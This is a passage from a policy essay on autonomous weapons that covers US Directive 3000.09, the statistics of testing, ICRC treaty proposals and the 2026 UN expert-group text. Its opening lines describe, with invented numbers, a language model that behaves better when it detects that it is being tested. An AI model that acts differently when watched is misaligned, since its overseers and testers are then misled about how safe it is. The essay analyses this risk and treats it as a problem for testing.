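When *s* rises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, although the model is just as dangerous in situations it classifies as real. These numbers are invented, and the newer models may in fact be better behaved. But testing is the ordinary way to show that a weapon is reliable, and a language model, unlike a missile's fuse, may behave differently when it detects a test.

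### None of these models was a weapon

Supporters of military AI can object that nobody built or tested any of these systems as a weapon. The wargames used general-purpose models, and AISI had turned off the safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. The developer of a real weapon would limit what the model could do. A model that can only label vehicles, for example, can't create fake accounts, whatever it learned in training. The developer would also train the model on military data and test it on its intended task.

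This seems right about error rates. A commander cannot determine from the figures in these studies how often a language model would attack the wrong target. The Pentagon's version of Claude was also separate from the commercial one, and the District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it for use.

The objection is weaker as a reply to Anthropic. The Pentagon had asked for permission to use a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose, and the company's usage policy restricted applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". Anthropic refused partly because nobody had built Claude as a weapon. Amodei's claim seems reasonable for general-purpose models in early 2026, even without a published error rate. It is much less informative about a narrow system designed for one kind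 of target and tested for years. A good trial of such a system would be better evidence than any number of wargames.

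## US Directive 3000.09: testing and approval instead of a ban

American policy on autonomous weapons relies on testing and does not ban any type of weapon. The Pentagon set out this policy in Directive 3000.09, an internal order issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Writing in *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called the revision the first major update. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new text, said it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

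The policy treats unpredictability as an engineering problem. Engineers can make errors rarer by testing, commanders can restrict where and how long a weapon operates, and trained operators can learn when not to rely on it. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so the policy's supporters see no need for a special ban. They can accept premises 1 to 3 as a description of the risk, but they maintain that tests and limits can make a weapon's effects foreseeable enough to satisfy premise 4.

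### Which weapons the directive covers

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a Patriot in automatic mode counts. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group must be particular, like one formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

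The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software like Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't attack them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgment by sending a drone over open sea for ten minutes and letting its software choose which ship to attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports an official's assurance in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop. That may describe current practice, but the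 directive doesn't require it.

### Tests, approvals and exceptions

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when a system's parts interact.

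The Pentagon doesn't deny premise 2. The directive's definition of "failure" includes decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. But minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no number for what is acceptable. It assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

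Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them.

| | Before development | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
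| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Results of those tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Control | A design that allows human judgement and accounts for risks to non-targets | Trained operators, clear controls, and monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

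Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or numerous to handle otherwise, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. The Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exemption, even though it contributed to a fatal shootdown in 2003. Non-lethal weapons that use no physical force and target only objects are exempt too. An autonomous weapon designed to attack people needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for "urgent military need".

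The exemptions and the waiver apply only to the senior review, so the military must still test the weapon and examine its legality. Semi-autonomous weapons can differ little from autonomous ones. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could already attack on their own and count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires an operator to choose the target. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but the switch may require no engineering work.

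Outsiders can't judge how strict the senior review is or whether it has stopped any bad weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers and noted that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had been or would be subject to review.

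### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target in a share *p* of encounters. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is where the rule of thumb used for the Patriot comes from. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If errors occur, they need more:

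| Errors during testing | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test by chance. If its true error rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, it still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials.

Three thousand trials is a lot but feasible, especially since testers can fly a drone over targets without letting it explode. Making the trials independent is harder. Suppose testers fly 30 missions and the drone classifies 100 vehicles on each. Errors on the same flight will be correlated, because the light, weather and camera are the same. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 results are equivalent to only about 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 1.1%, 11 times what the testers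 wanted to show.

The trials must also resemble the weapon's use in war. If a share *u* of real encounters involves conditions that nobody tested, the weapon might fail in all of them, so the upper bound becomes:

(1 − *u*) × 3 / *n* + *u*

With 3,000 clean trials and *u* at 5%, this is 5.1%. Ten times as many trials of the same kind lower it only to 5.0%. The true rate may be far better, since a weapon won't necessarily fail in new conditions, but the trials can't show that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines "reliability" as working without failure under given conditions, while "robustness" also covers conditions the designers didn't intend. Clean trials are good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of robustness.

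### Opponents and software updates

An opponent will try to make *u* as large as possible. The directive demands tests against adaptive adversaries, which more or less requires the Pentagon to hire people to play the enemy. But their attempts to fool the weapon are not a random sample of what a real enemy will try, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply. If a team spends a month trying to fool a recogniser and fails, that mostly shows that it is hard to fool in that time. Marines got past DARPA's sensor with a cardboard box, and an enemy whose soldiers are dying has a much stronger reason to look for similar tricks.

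Limits on place and time can recover some of the lost confidence. A drone allowed to fly for only ten minutes over open sea will meet fewer unfamiliar objects, and the enemy has less chance to add new ones. If these limits cut *u* from 5% to 0.1%, the upper bound after 3,000 clean trials falls from 5.1% to 0.2%. This holds only if the limits work. A clock is hard to jam, but a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its area.

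Simulated trials are weaker evidence of a low error rate than their number suggests. Suppose a recogniser makes no errors in a million simulated encounters. Engineers then check the simulator by recreating 200 live trials in it, and every result matches. By the 3/*n* rule, the simulator could still disagree with reality in 1.5% of cases, so the bound on the real error rate is about 1.5%, not three in a million. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 this way would take about 3,000 matching live trials, as many as with no simulator. Simulation is much better for finding errors. If it shows that the recogniser has trouble at dawn or in snow, engineers can concentrate their live trials on those conditions.

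Wallach warns that every software fix requires new tests. A developer who updated a drone every two weeks and repeated the full test each time would need 78,000 clean trials a year. The directive doesn't require the full test after every change. It requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that changes haven't damaged critical safety features, and additional tests for new operating states.

Engineers can reuse some of the old version's test evidence by running both versions on the same recorded sensor data. The new version can make an error only where the old one did or where their answers differ. If the old error rate was at most 0.1% and the answers differ on 0.2% of the recordings, the new error rate is at most about 0.3%, as long as the recordings resemble real use. This may be good enough for a small fix, but perhaps not for a retrained network, whose answers may change in many places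 at once.

The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon with new data. This is sensible, because a weapon that nobody can correct will keep making the same mistake, but each correction also makes earlier tests weaker evidence that the weapon is safe. In a war where both sides change their equipment every few weeks, an army may have to choose between a well-tested version that the enemy has learned to fool and a new one that has had little testing.

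### Legal reviews and the case for existing law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews anyway, including for modified weapons. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.

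For a learned weapon, the lawyers need test results to answer the question about aiming. They have to decide whether an error rate of, say, 1 in 1,000 is low enough, and the law gives no figure. They also have to decide where that rate applies. A recogniser might be acceptable against warships at sea but not in a town, so a useful review has to attach conditions to its approval.

Reviewing a weapon that continues to learn after its release is much harder. Suppose an army has 500 drones and each adjusts its weights after every mission. Within a month the army could have 500 different recognisers, none of which the lawyers examined. Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ "substantially" from the approved ones. That rule works when an engineer proposes a change, but not when the weapon changes itself and nobody has measured by how much. Fixing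 the weights before use, as most developers do, avoids this problem but makes the weapon slower to adapt.

States have not agreed on when a change to a system requires another review. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, American diplomats said the question needed more time, and France said the agreed text had a gap on legal reviews of modified systems, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI. It wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.

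Russia is right that existing law applies. A commander who launches a weapon likely to hit civilians indiscriminately breaks the law whether software or a gunner chooses the targets. A new treaty could also be too broad, prohibiting even defensive guns that have protected ships for decades. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that existing law governs human decisions and doesn't fit attacks in which software selects the target. This claim seems too strong, because somebody still decides to launch the weapon.

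A better objection is that existing law leaves too many decisions to the state that wants the weapon. That state picks the acceptable error rate, runs the tests, reviews the results and usually keeps them secret. Two governments could apply the same rules to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would have to explain why. A treaty could at least set common conditions for testing and use, though it would not necessarily fix this.

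### Whether autonomy reduces harm to civilians

The United States and Russia also argue that restrictions could lead to more civilian deaths. President Trump claims in his memorandum that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the negative effects of using force, but neither country gave figures.

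The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the most detailed case for this claim. A soldier who sees someone raise what might be a gun may have to shoot at once or risk dying. Arkin argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is certain, or until someone shoots at it. He adds that robots don't act out of fear, anger or revenge. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin doesn't think machines are ready, and has supported a moratorium until they can follow the law at least as well as soldiers do.

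Arkin's argument about self-defence fits some real accidents. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 fired partly because it believed a missile was about to hit it. If nobody had been near the launcher, the army could have waited and risked losing a radar. But it might not have wanted to, because the radar also protected other people. Arkin's robot would likewise hold fire only if its owner were willing to lose it.

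A remotely piloted drone has the same advantage. Its pilot is far away and doesn't need to shoot in self-defence, so the argument supports removing soldiers from danger more than removing them from the decision. An autonomous weapon also doesn't get angry or tired, and it keeps working when jamming cuts the link. But the army loses the pilot's ability to notice that something is wrong.

Waiting also helps only if the machine can eventually identify who is a fighter. Fear did not cause the mistakes in the Air Force recogniser and Lavender's lists, and waiting longer would not have corrected them. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it strikes, so it has no self-defence to give up.

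There is very little direct evidence on whether autonomous weapons kill civilians more often than soldiers or piloted drones do. The three deaths in Ukraine in July 2026, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes as civilian, show that autonomous weapons can kill civilians, but not how often they do. To make the comparison, researchers would need to know how many attacks each carried out in similar conditions and who was killed. No government has published such a comparison.

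Even a lower rate of civilian deaths per attack would not guarantee fewer deaths overall. If a weapon halves that rate, the total still rises once an army attacks more than twice as often, which cheap drones make quite plausible. The claim that autonomy could reduce harm is reasonable for some uses, such as defending a ship against missiles, but careful trials are still needed to test it.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

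The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Tan (2026), relaying The Washington Post for Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, wrote that the government had not published a new version by late September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, although officials could be using an unreleased revision.

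The direction of the rewrite is unclear. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, robust and controllable systems, standard test methods and a test range for AI. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

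Some members of Congress want to put the safeguards into law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would add planning and oversight rules for autonomous weapons to the legal code governing the armed forces. Its stated policy is still to use autonomy as much as practicable. Congress has already enacted a section on notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

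Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to get drones to its forces much faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten the slow approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the Pentagon, so the new command will need the tests and approvals the directive requires, unless the rewrite changes them first.

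## The Red Cross proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons outright, which Directive 3000.09 does not do. For years it had left open whether limits should take the form of law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) called for binding rules in three parts:

1. Prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
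2. Prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.
3. Restrict all the others by type of target, duration, area, number of attacks, presence of civilians and human supervision.

The words "designed or used" mean that the first rule would prohibit both weapons whose effects are unforeseeable everywhere and the use of otherwise acceptable weapons in places where nobody can foresee their effects. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021), the German researcher Frank Sauer called the announcement "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC's positions had greatly affected the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

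### Why unforeseeable effects make an attack unlawful

Additional Protocol I forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers don't direct it at a specific military objective, if they use a weapon they can't direct at one, or if they can't limit the weapon's effects as the law requires.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, bases its case on a commander's duty to judge, before activating an autonomous weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The commander has this duty because legal duties fall on people, not on weapons. The judgment has to cover the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander who doesn't know what could trigger the weapon can't make this judgment, and the ICRC compares using such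 a weapon to "blind firing". On this view, the weapon itself is unlawful if the problem arises in all normal uses, but if it arises only in some places, the weapon is lawful and only attacks in those places are unlawful.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) disputes one step, arguing that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object, so nobody can complete it before the weapon has found one. If Sari is right, even excellent foresight at launch does not fulfil that duty. Either a person has to keep checking until the strike, or the machine has to do part of the checking, but the ICRC holds that people can't delegate legal judgements to machines.

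### One drone with and without the limits

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that searches for enemy armoured vehicles and dives onto them. In tests, it recognises 99% of the vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

Suppose the drone carries missiles instead, so that it can attack repeatedly, and a commander sends it to patrol 100 square miles, including a town, for 24 hours. If it meets *n* school buses and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With invented numbers of buses, the limits have these effects:

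| Conditions | School buses it meets | Chance of attacking a bus |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours over the whole area | 40 | 99% |
| One hour at night over the whole area | 2 | 19% |
| One hour at night over open country | One bus in every ten flights | 1% |
| The same, with an operator who stops half the mistaken attacks | One bus in every ten flights | 0.5% |

A shorter flight leaves less time for the situation to change, and a smaller area is easier to check before launch. Limiting the number of attacks reduces the damage from mistakes, though it doesn't prevent the first one. The drone in the top row would attack four buses on average without a limit, but at most one if it were limited to a single attack.

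The commander can choose these limits well only because testers discovered the problem with school buses. The ICRC's strictest restriction allows autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, so the commander doesn't need to know which civilian objects the software would misidentify as tanks. That probably makes this restriction the best answer to premise 1, that nobody can list a learned system's errors in advance.

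It is also the restriction that would constrain militaries the most, because it rules out using these weapons in towns, where more and more fighting takes place. The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* was less strict and proposed limits that would help avoid "concentrations of civilians".

Trumbull's own limits are even milder. The drone would fly at night, stay at least 500 feet from schools, and carry a smaller munition in built-up areas. The night limit assumes that school buses are empty at night, but in a war they may be full of people leaving a city.

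### Why the ICRC would allow tanks as targets but not buses

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars normally qualify by their nature. Other objects, such as a hotel where troops are staying or a bridge they are about to cross, qualify only because of their location, their current use or the enemy's plans for them.

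The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A perfect recogniser would not prevent this mistake, because the bus looks the same whether it is carrying troops or civilians.

The danger grows with the length of the flight. Suppose an army keeps such buses for six hours on average and is equally likely to return one at any moment. The share still in military use *t* hours after launch is then *e* to the power −*t*/6, which is 85% after one hour and 2% after 24 hours.

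The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Earlier drafts of the GGE's text contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked states to put it back.

The restriction has a drawback. Wood (2025) notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults because they were short of military ones. Under the restriction, autonomous weapons could not attack these vehicles even while soldiers were using them, although piloted drones could. An army might then use more civilian vehicles to protect its soldiers, which would make it harder to tell civilians from soldiers. The restriction also doesn't guarantee that an attack is lawful. The three tanks that Campbell refused to fire on in Somalia were military by nature, but children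 were playing inside them.

### How much understanding is "sufficient"

In 2021 Scharre told Defense One that if states took up the proposal, the debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". The word "sufficiently" in the proposal leaves this open. In later papers the ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty", which doesn't set a threshold either.

A single numerical threshold would probably be a mistake, because a 1% chance of hitting the wrong object may be acceptable far out at sea but unacceptable beside a school. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a tendency to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a single threshold. The law already relies on standards without numbers, such as "excessive" civilian harm. Wood, a critic of broad bans, also thinks the question is whether a weapon is predictable enough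 for a particular mission.

A more serious problem is that the rule could prohibit almost every learned weapon or very few, depending on how strictly it is read. Under the treaty wording that the ICRC proposed in 2024, users must be able to explain how the weapon will function, including what will trigger it. Given premise 1, a strict reading would exclude nearly all learned targeting. If "objects that look like tanks" is a good enough explanation, most learned weapons would pass.

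The December 2025 paper doesn't settle whether weapons that stop learning before activation count as unpredictable. Its legal analysis raises the most concern about weapons that keep learning after activation, but its final recommendations describe any weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. The difference matters a lot because most developers fix the weights before use.

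States could avoid part of the problem by setting numerical limits. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, allows certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single object. A maximum flight time or number of attacks would be easier to verify than a "sufficient" level of understanding, although a limit set in software is harder to inspect than the number of submunitions in a weapon.

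### Whether the rule repeats existing law

The ICRC argues that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can foresee, so critics can fairly ask what the first prohibition would add. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that a treaty would commit them to a common understanding. It also thinks legal reviews by individual states can't replace international limits.

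The proposal's main precedent is the regulation of landmines. States had agreed on a general rule against indiscriminate attacks in 1977, but they still adopted specific rules on mines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996. In 1997 most of them decided these rules were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

This history is good evidence that general rules may need specific ones beside them. But the 1997 treaty bans a weapon that inspectors can recognise. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would leave each state to decide whether its own weapon was unpredictable, much as existing law does. The objection therefore seems strong against that ban. It is weak against the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature, which go beyond what states agree the law requires. In August 2026 the ICRC said it had added those two rules partly so that the text would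 not "merely restate" existing law.

### The comparison with bombs and artillery

Shells and bombs can't tell a soldier from a civilian, so under the law that task falls to the people who fire them. Wood argues that the same rule should apply to autonomous weapons, and gives the example of an enemy command post in a city with five to ten civilian workers inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake some mops for rifles and some telephones for pistols. Wood concludes that if the command post is important enough to justify the bomb, the commander may use the drone and is even obliged to prefer it.

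The usual objection is that the drone would select civilians as targets, whereas the bomb would kill them incidentally. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command post, and that a drone is not an agent that could break the law by itself. This seems a good argument about harm, but the example mainly challenges the ICRC's second prohibition, on targeting people. The commander knows roughly how many mistakes the drone will make, and which kinds, so the drone is predictable enough to be allowed under at least a loose reading of the first prohibition.

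Artillery is also uncertain in a different way from a drone that searches for targets. A shell that misses usually lands near the aim point, and test firings show how widely shells scatter. If nearly all land within 100 metres, the commander has to examine about 0.03 square kilometres. Trumbull's drone could strike anywhere in 100 square miles, about 8,000 times that area, and where it strikes by mistake depends on what is there. Trumbull points out that circumstances can also change while a long-range conventional weapon is in flight, but the drone may search for hours, which gives them more time to change.

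The difference in predictability between an autonomous weapon and an artillery shell is one of degree. A drone confined to one field for two minutes may be about as predictable as a shell. The comparison with artillery therefore supports the ICRC's proposed limits on area and time better than it supports having no special rules.

### Explaining a weapon and predicting it

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) criticises the demand that users be able to explain a weapon, for much the same reason that Wood and Rebera give for trusting soldiers with opaque systems. Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. They may also make soldiers trust it too much. London's argument about lithium, which doctors use safely without knowing how it works, also counts against the demand.

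The ICRC replies that investigators need to know why a weapon struck a particular person or object in order to hold somebody responsible. It adds that understanding a weapon helps users predict what will happen in new conditions. In the ICRC's example, someone who knows that a guided bomb follows a laser can work out that smoke may defeat it, even without having tested it in smoke.

This second reply works well for sensors but less well for learned recognition. A commander who knows that a drone uses a camera can predict that it will have trouble in fog, but not which tractors its software will mistake for tanks.

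It seems better to require users to foresee a weapon's effects, and developers to provide whatever explanations help with that, than to ban every weapon that nobody can fully explain. The ICRC may be moving in this direction. The July 2026 draft prohibits the use of weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and deals with explainability in a separate requirement. The ICRC asked states to keep both provisions and did not ask them to add explainability to the prohibition.

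### Why the ICRC would also ban weapons that target people

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people doesn't depend on the software being unpredictable. The ICRC gives an ethical reason and a legal one. The ethical reason is that a machine process should not decide who lives or dies, because this removes human responsibility and treats the victim as sensor data. Leaving the decision to a machine also removes the chance that a soldier who could lawfully shoot will choose not to.

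Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change within seconds and often depends on context. Soldiers who are surrendering, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, are protected from attack. States disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a request to talk. A weapon that reliably shot everyone holding a rifle would be highly predictable in the technical sense, but it would also shoot a soldier who was about to lay the rifle down. This uncertainty is about people, so a more transparent recognition system would not remove it.

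Wood replies that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise gestures such as raised hands. Pilots and gunners often can't see who is wounded, and the law judges them by the information reasonably available to them. This is a fair reply to the claim that such weapons could never be lawful. But attackers must also take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, so a drone's limited ability to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers may not excuse a commander who could have used a weapon with a human operator.

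The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but considers them most acute when the weapon targets people directly. Its proposed treaty wording would therefore prohibit a drone that targets soldiers but allow one that targets tanks, even though destroying a tank usually kills the crew. This distinction is workable in law, but the ethical principle that no machine should decide who dies would rule out both drones.

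The ICRC added practical reasons in 2026, warning that police forces, armed groups and terrorists might also use such weapons. It had hoped for a ban before anyone developed them, as states had done with blinding lasers. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten drones near Chasiv Yar is accurate, that chance had passed by mid-2024.

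## The United Nations text of September 2026 and the November decision

In September 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed on elements that an international instrument on autonomous weapons could contain, but did not agree to turn those elements into a treaty. In November they gave the GGE two more years to write the instrument and postponed the decision on whether it will be legally binding.

### How governments reached an agreed text

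Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and decided to set up the GGE in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or voluntary rules. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats called it the rolling text.

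By September 2025, 42 countries considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 did. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, about half the treaty's members.

The text changed quickly in its last months. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, In den Bosch told delegates that he had issued a new rolling text on 5 June, put it into a draft report on 7 July, suggested further changes on 11 August and circulated a revised draft on 3 September. The final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates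 the agreement to 5 September, probably because the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

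Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record that the group understood this paragraph to define systems by what they can do. According to the United Nations transcript, the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or main function. This reading could cover weapons that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous only because its policy requires an operator to choose the target, and a government couldn't exclude such a weapon by promising to use it differently.

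The chair also explained that a system falls outside the definition if soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks its members, because the soldiers have then selected the targets. The weapon is autonomous if they specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and it determines which objects belong to that class. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but criticises the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the weapon's components to be "functionally integrated". Under that wording, a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Sari doubts In den Bosch's statement to delegates that the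 new words mean the same, because components can operate together much more loosely.

Sari is thinking of networks in which any of several sensors can find a target, any of several programs can check it, and any of several launchers can fire. With five sensors, three programs and four launchers, there are 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 possible chains, and adding one sensor creates 12 more. The chain that will carry out an attack may not be known in advance. Sari argues that because the definition depends on capability, a state might have to review every component that could contribute to an attack, including components that are not weapons. It is unclear whether the group intended this.

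The breadth isn't necessarily a flaw, as Sari accepts. Software like Maven recommends targets to people, so it is not an autonomous weapon by itself. But if an army connected the software's output directly to armed drones, the combined system could select and attack targets. A review that examined only the drones would miss the software that chose the targets.

### From the December draft to the adopted report

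*Rolling text*, the 18 December 2025 draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), shows how the group planned to deal with unpredictability. Several of its provisions changed before September, so the adopted report's wording differs from the draft's.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable effects | Prohibits use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Still in the text under discussion on 2 September |
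| Making and transferring weapons | States must not make or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully | The chair removed this on 3 September |
| Learning in use | The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | A paragraph on mission parameters was still there on 4 September |
| Testing | Includes "realistic simulations" | The word "realistic" was missing on 2 September |
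| Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable | Does not use these words | All four were under discussion on 2 September; "predictable and reliable" reportedly went in the last hours |
| Understanding the weapon | Capabilities, limits and effects "are understood" | Use and effects "can be understood", in the chair's description of the adopted report |

The prohibition in the first row is close to premise 4, that people may use a weapon only if they can foresee its effects well enough to obey the law. It applies "in the circumstances of their use", so it might allow a drone to operate for ten minutes over open sea but not for a day over a town. Unlike the ICRC's 2021 proposal, it doesn't require anyone to be able to explain the effects. A recognition system that nobody can explain would therefore be acceptable wherever a commander could confine the harm it might do.

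The word "and" could be read in two ways. The more natural reading is that users must be able to both anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. A commander who can predict that a weapon will start a fire in a town, but can't contain the fire, would then be breaking the rule. Someone might instead read the rule as covering only weapons whose effects people can neither anticipate nor limit.

Panama told the group on 2 September that this paragraph reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Its basis in existing law probably made it easier for states to accept, but also means it adds little for a government that already thinks its weapons comply.

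### Limits on use, learning and testing

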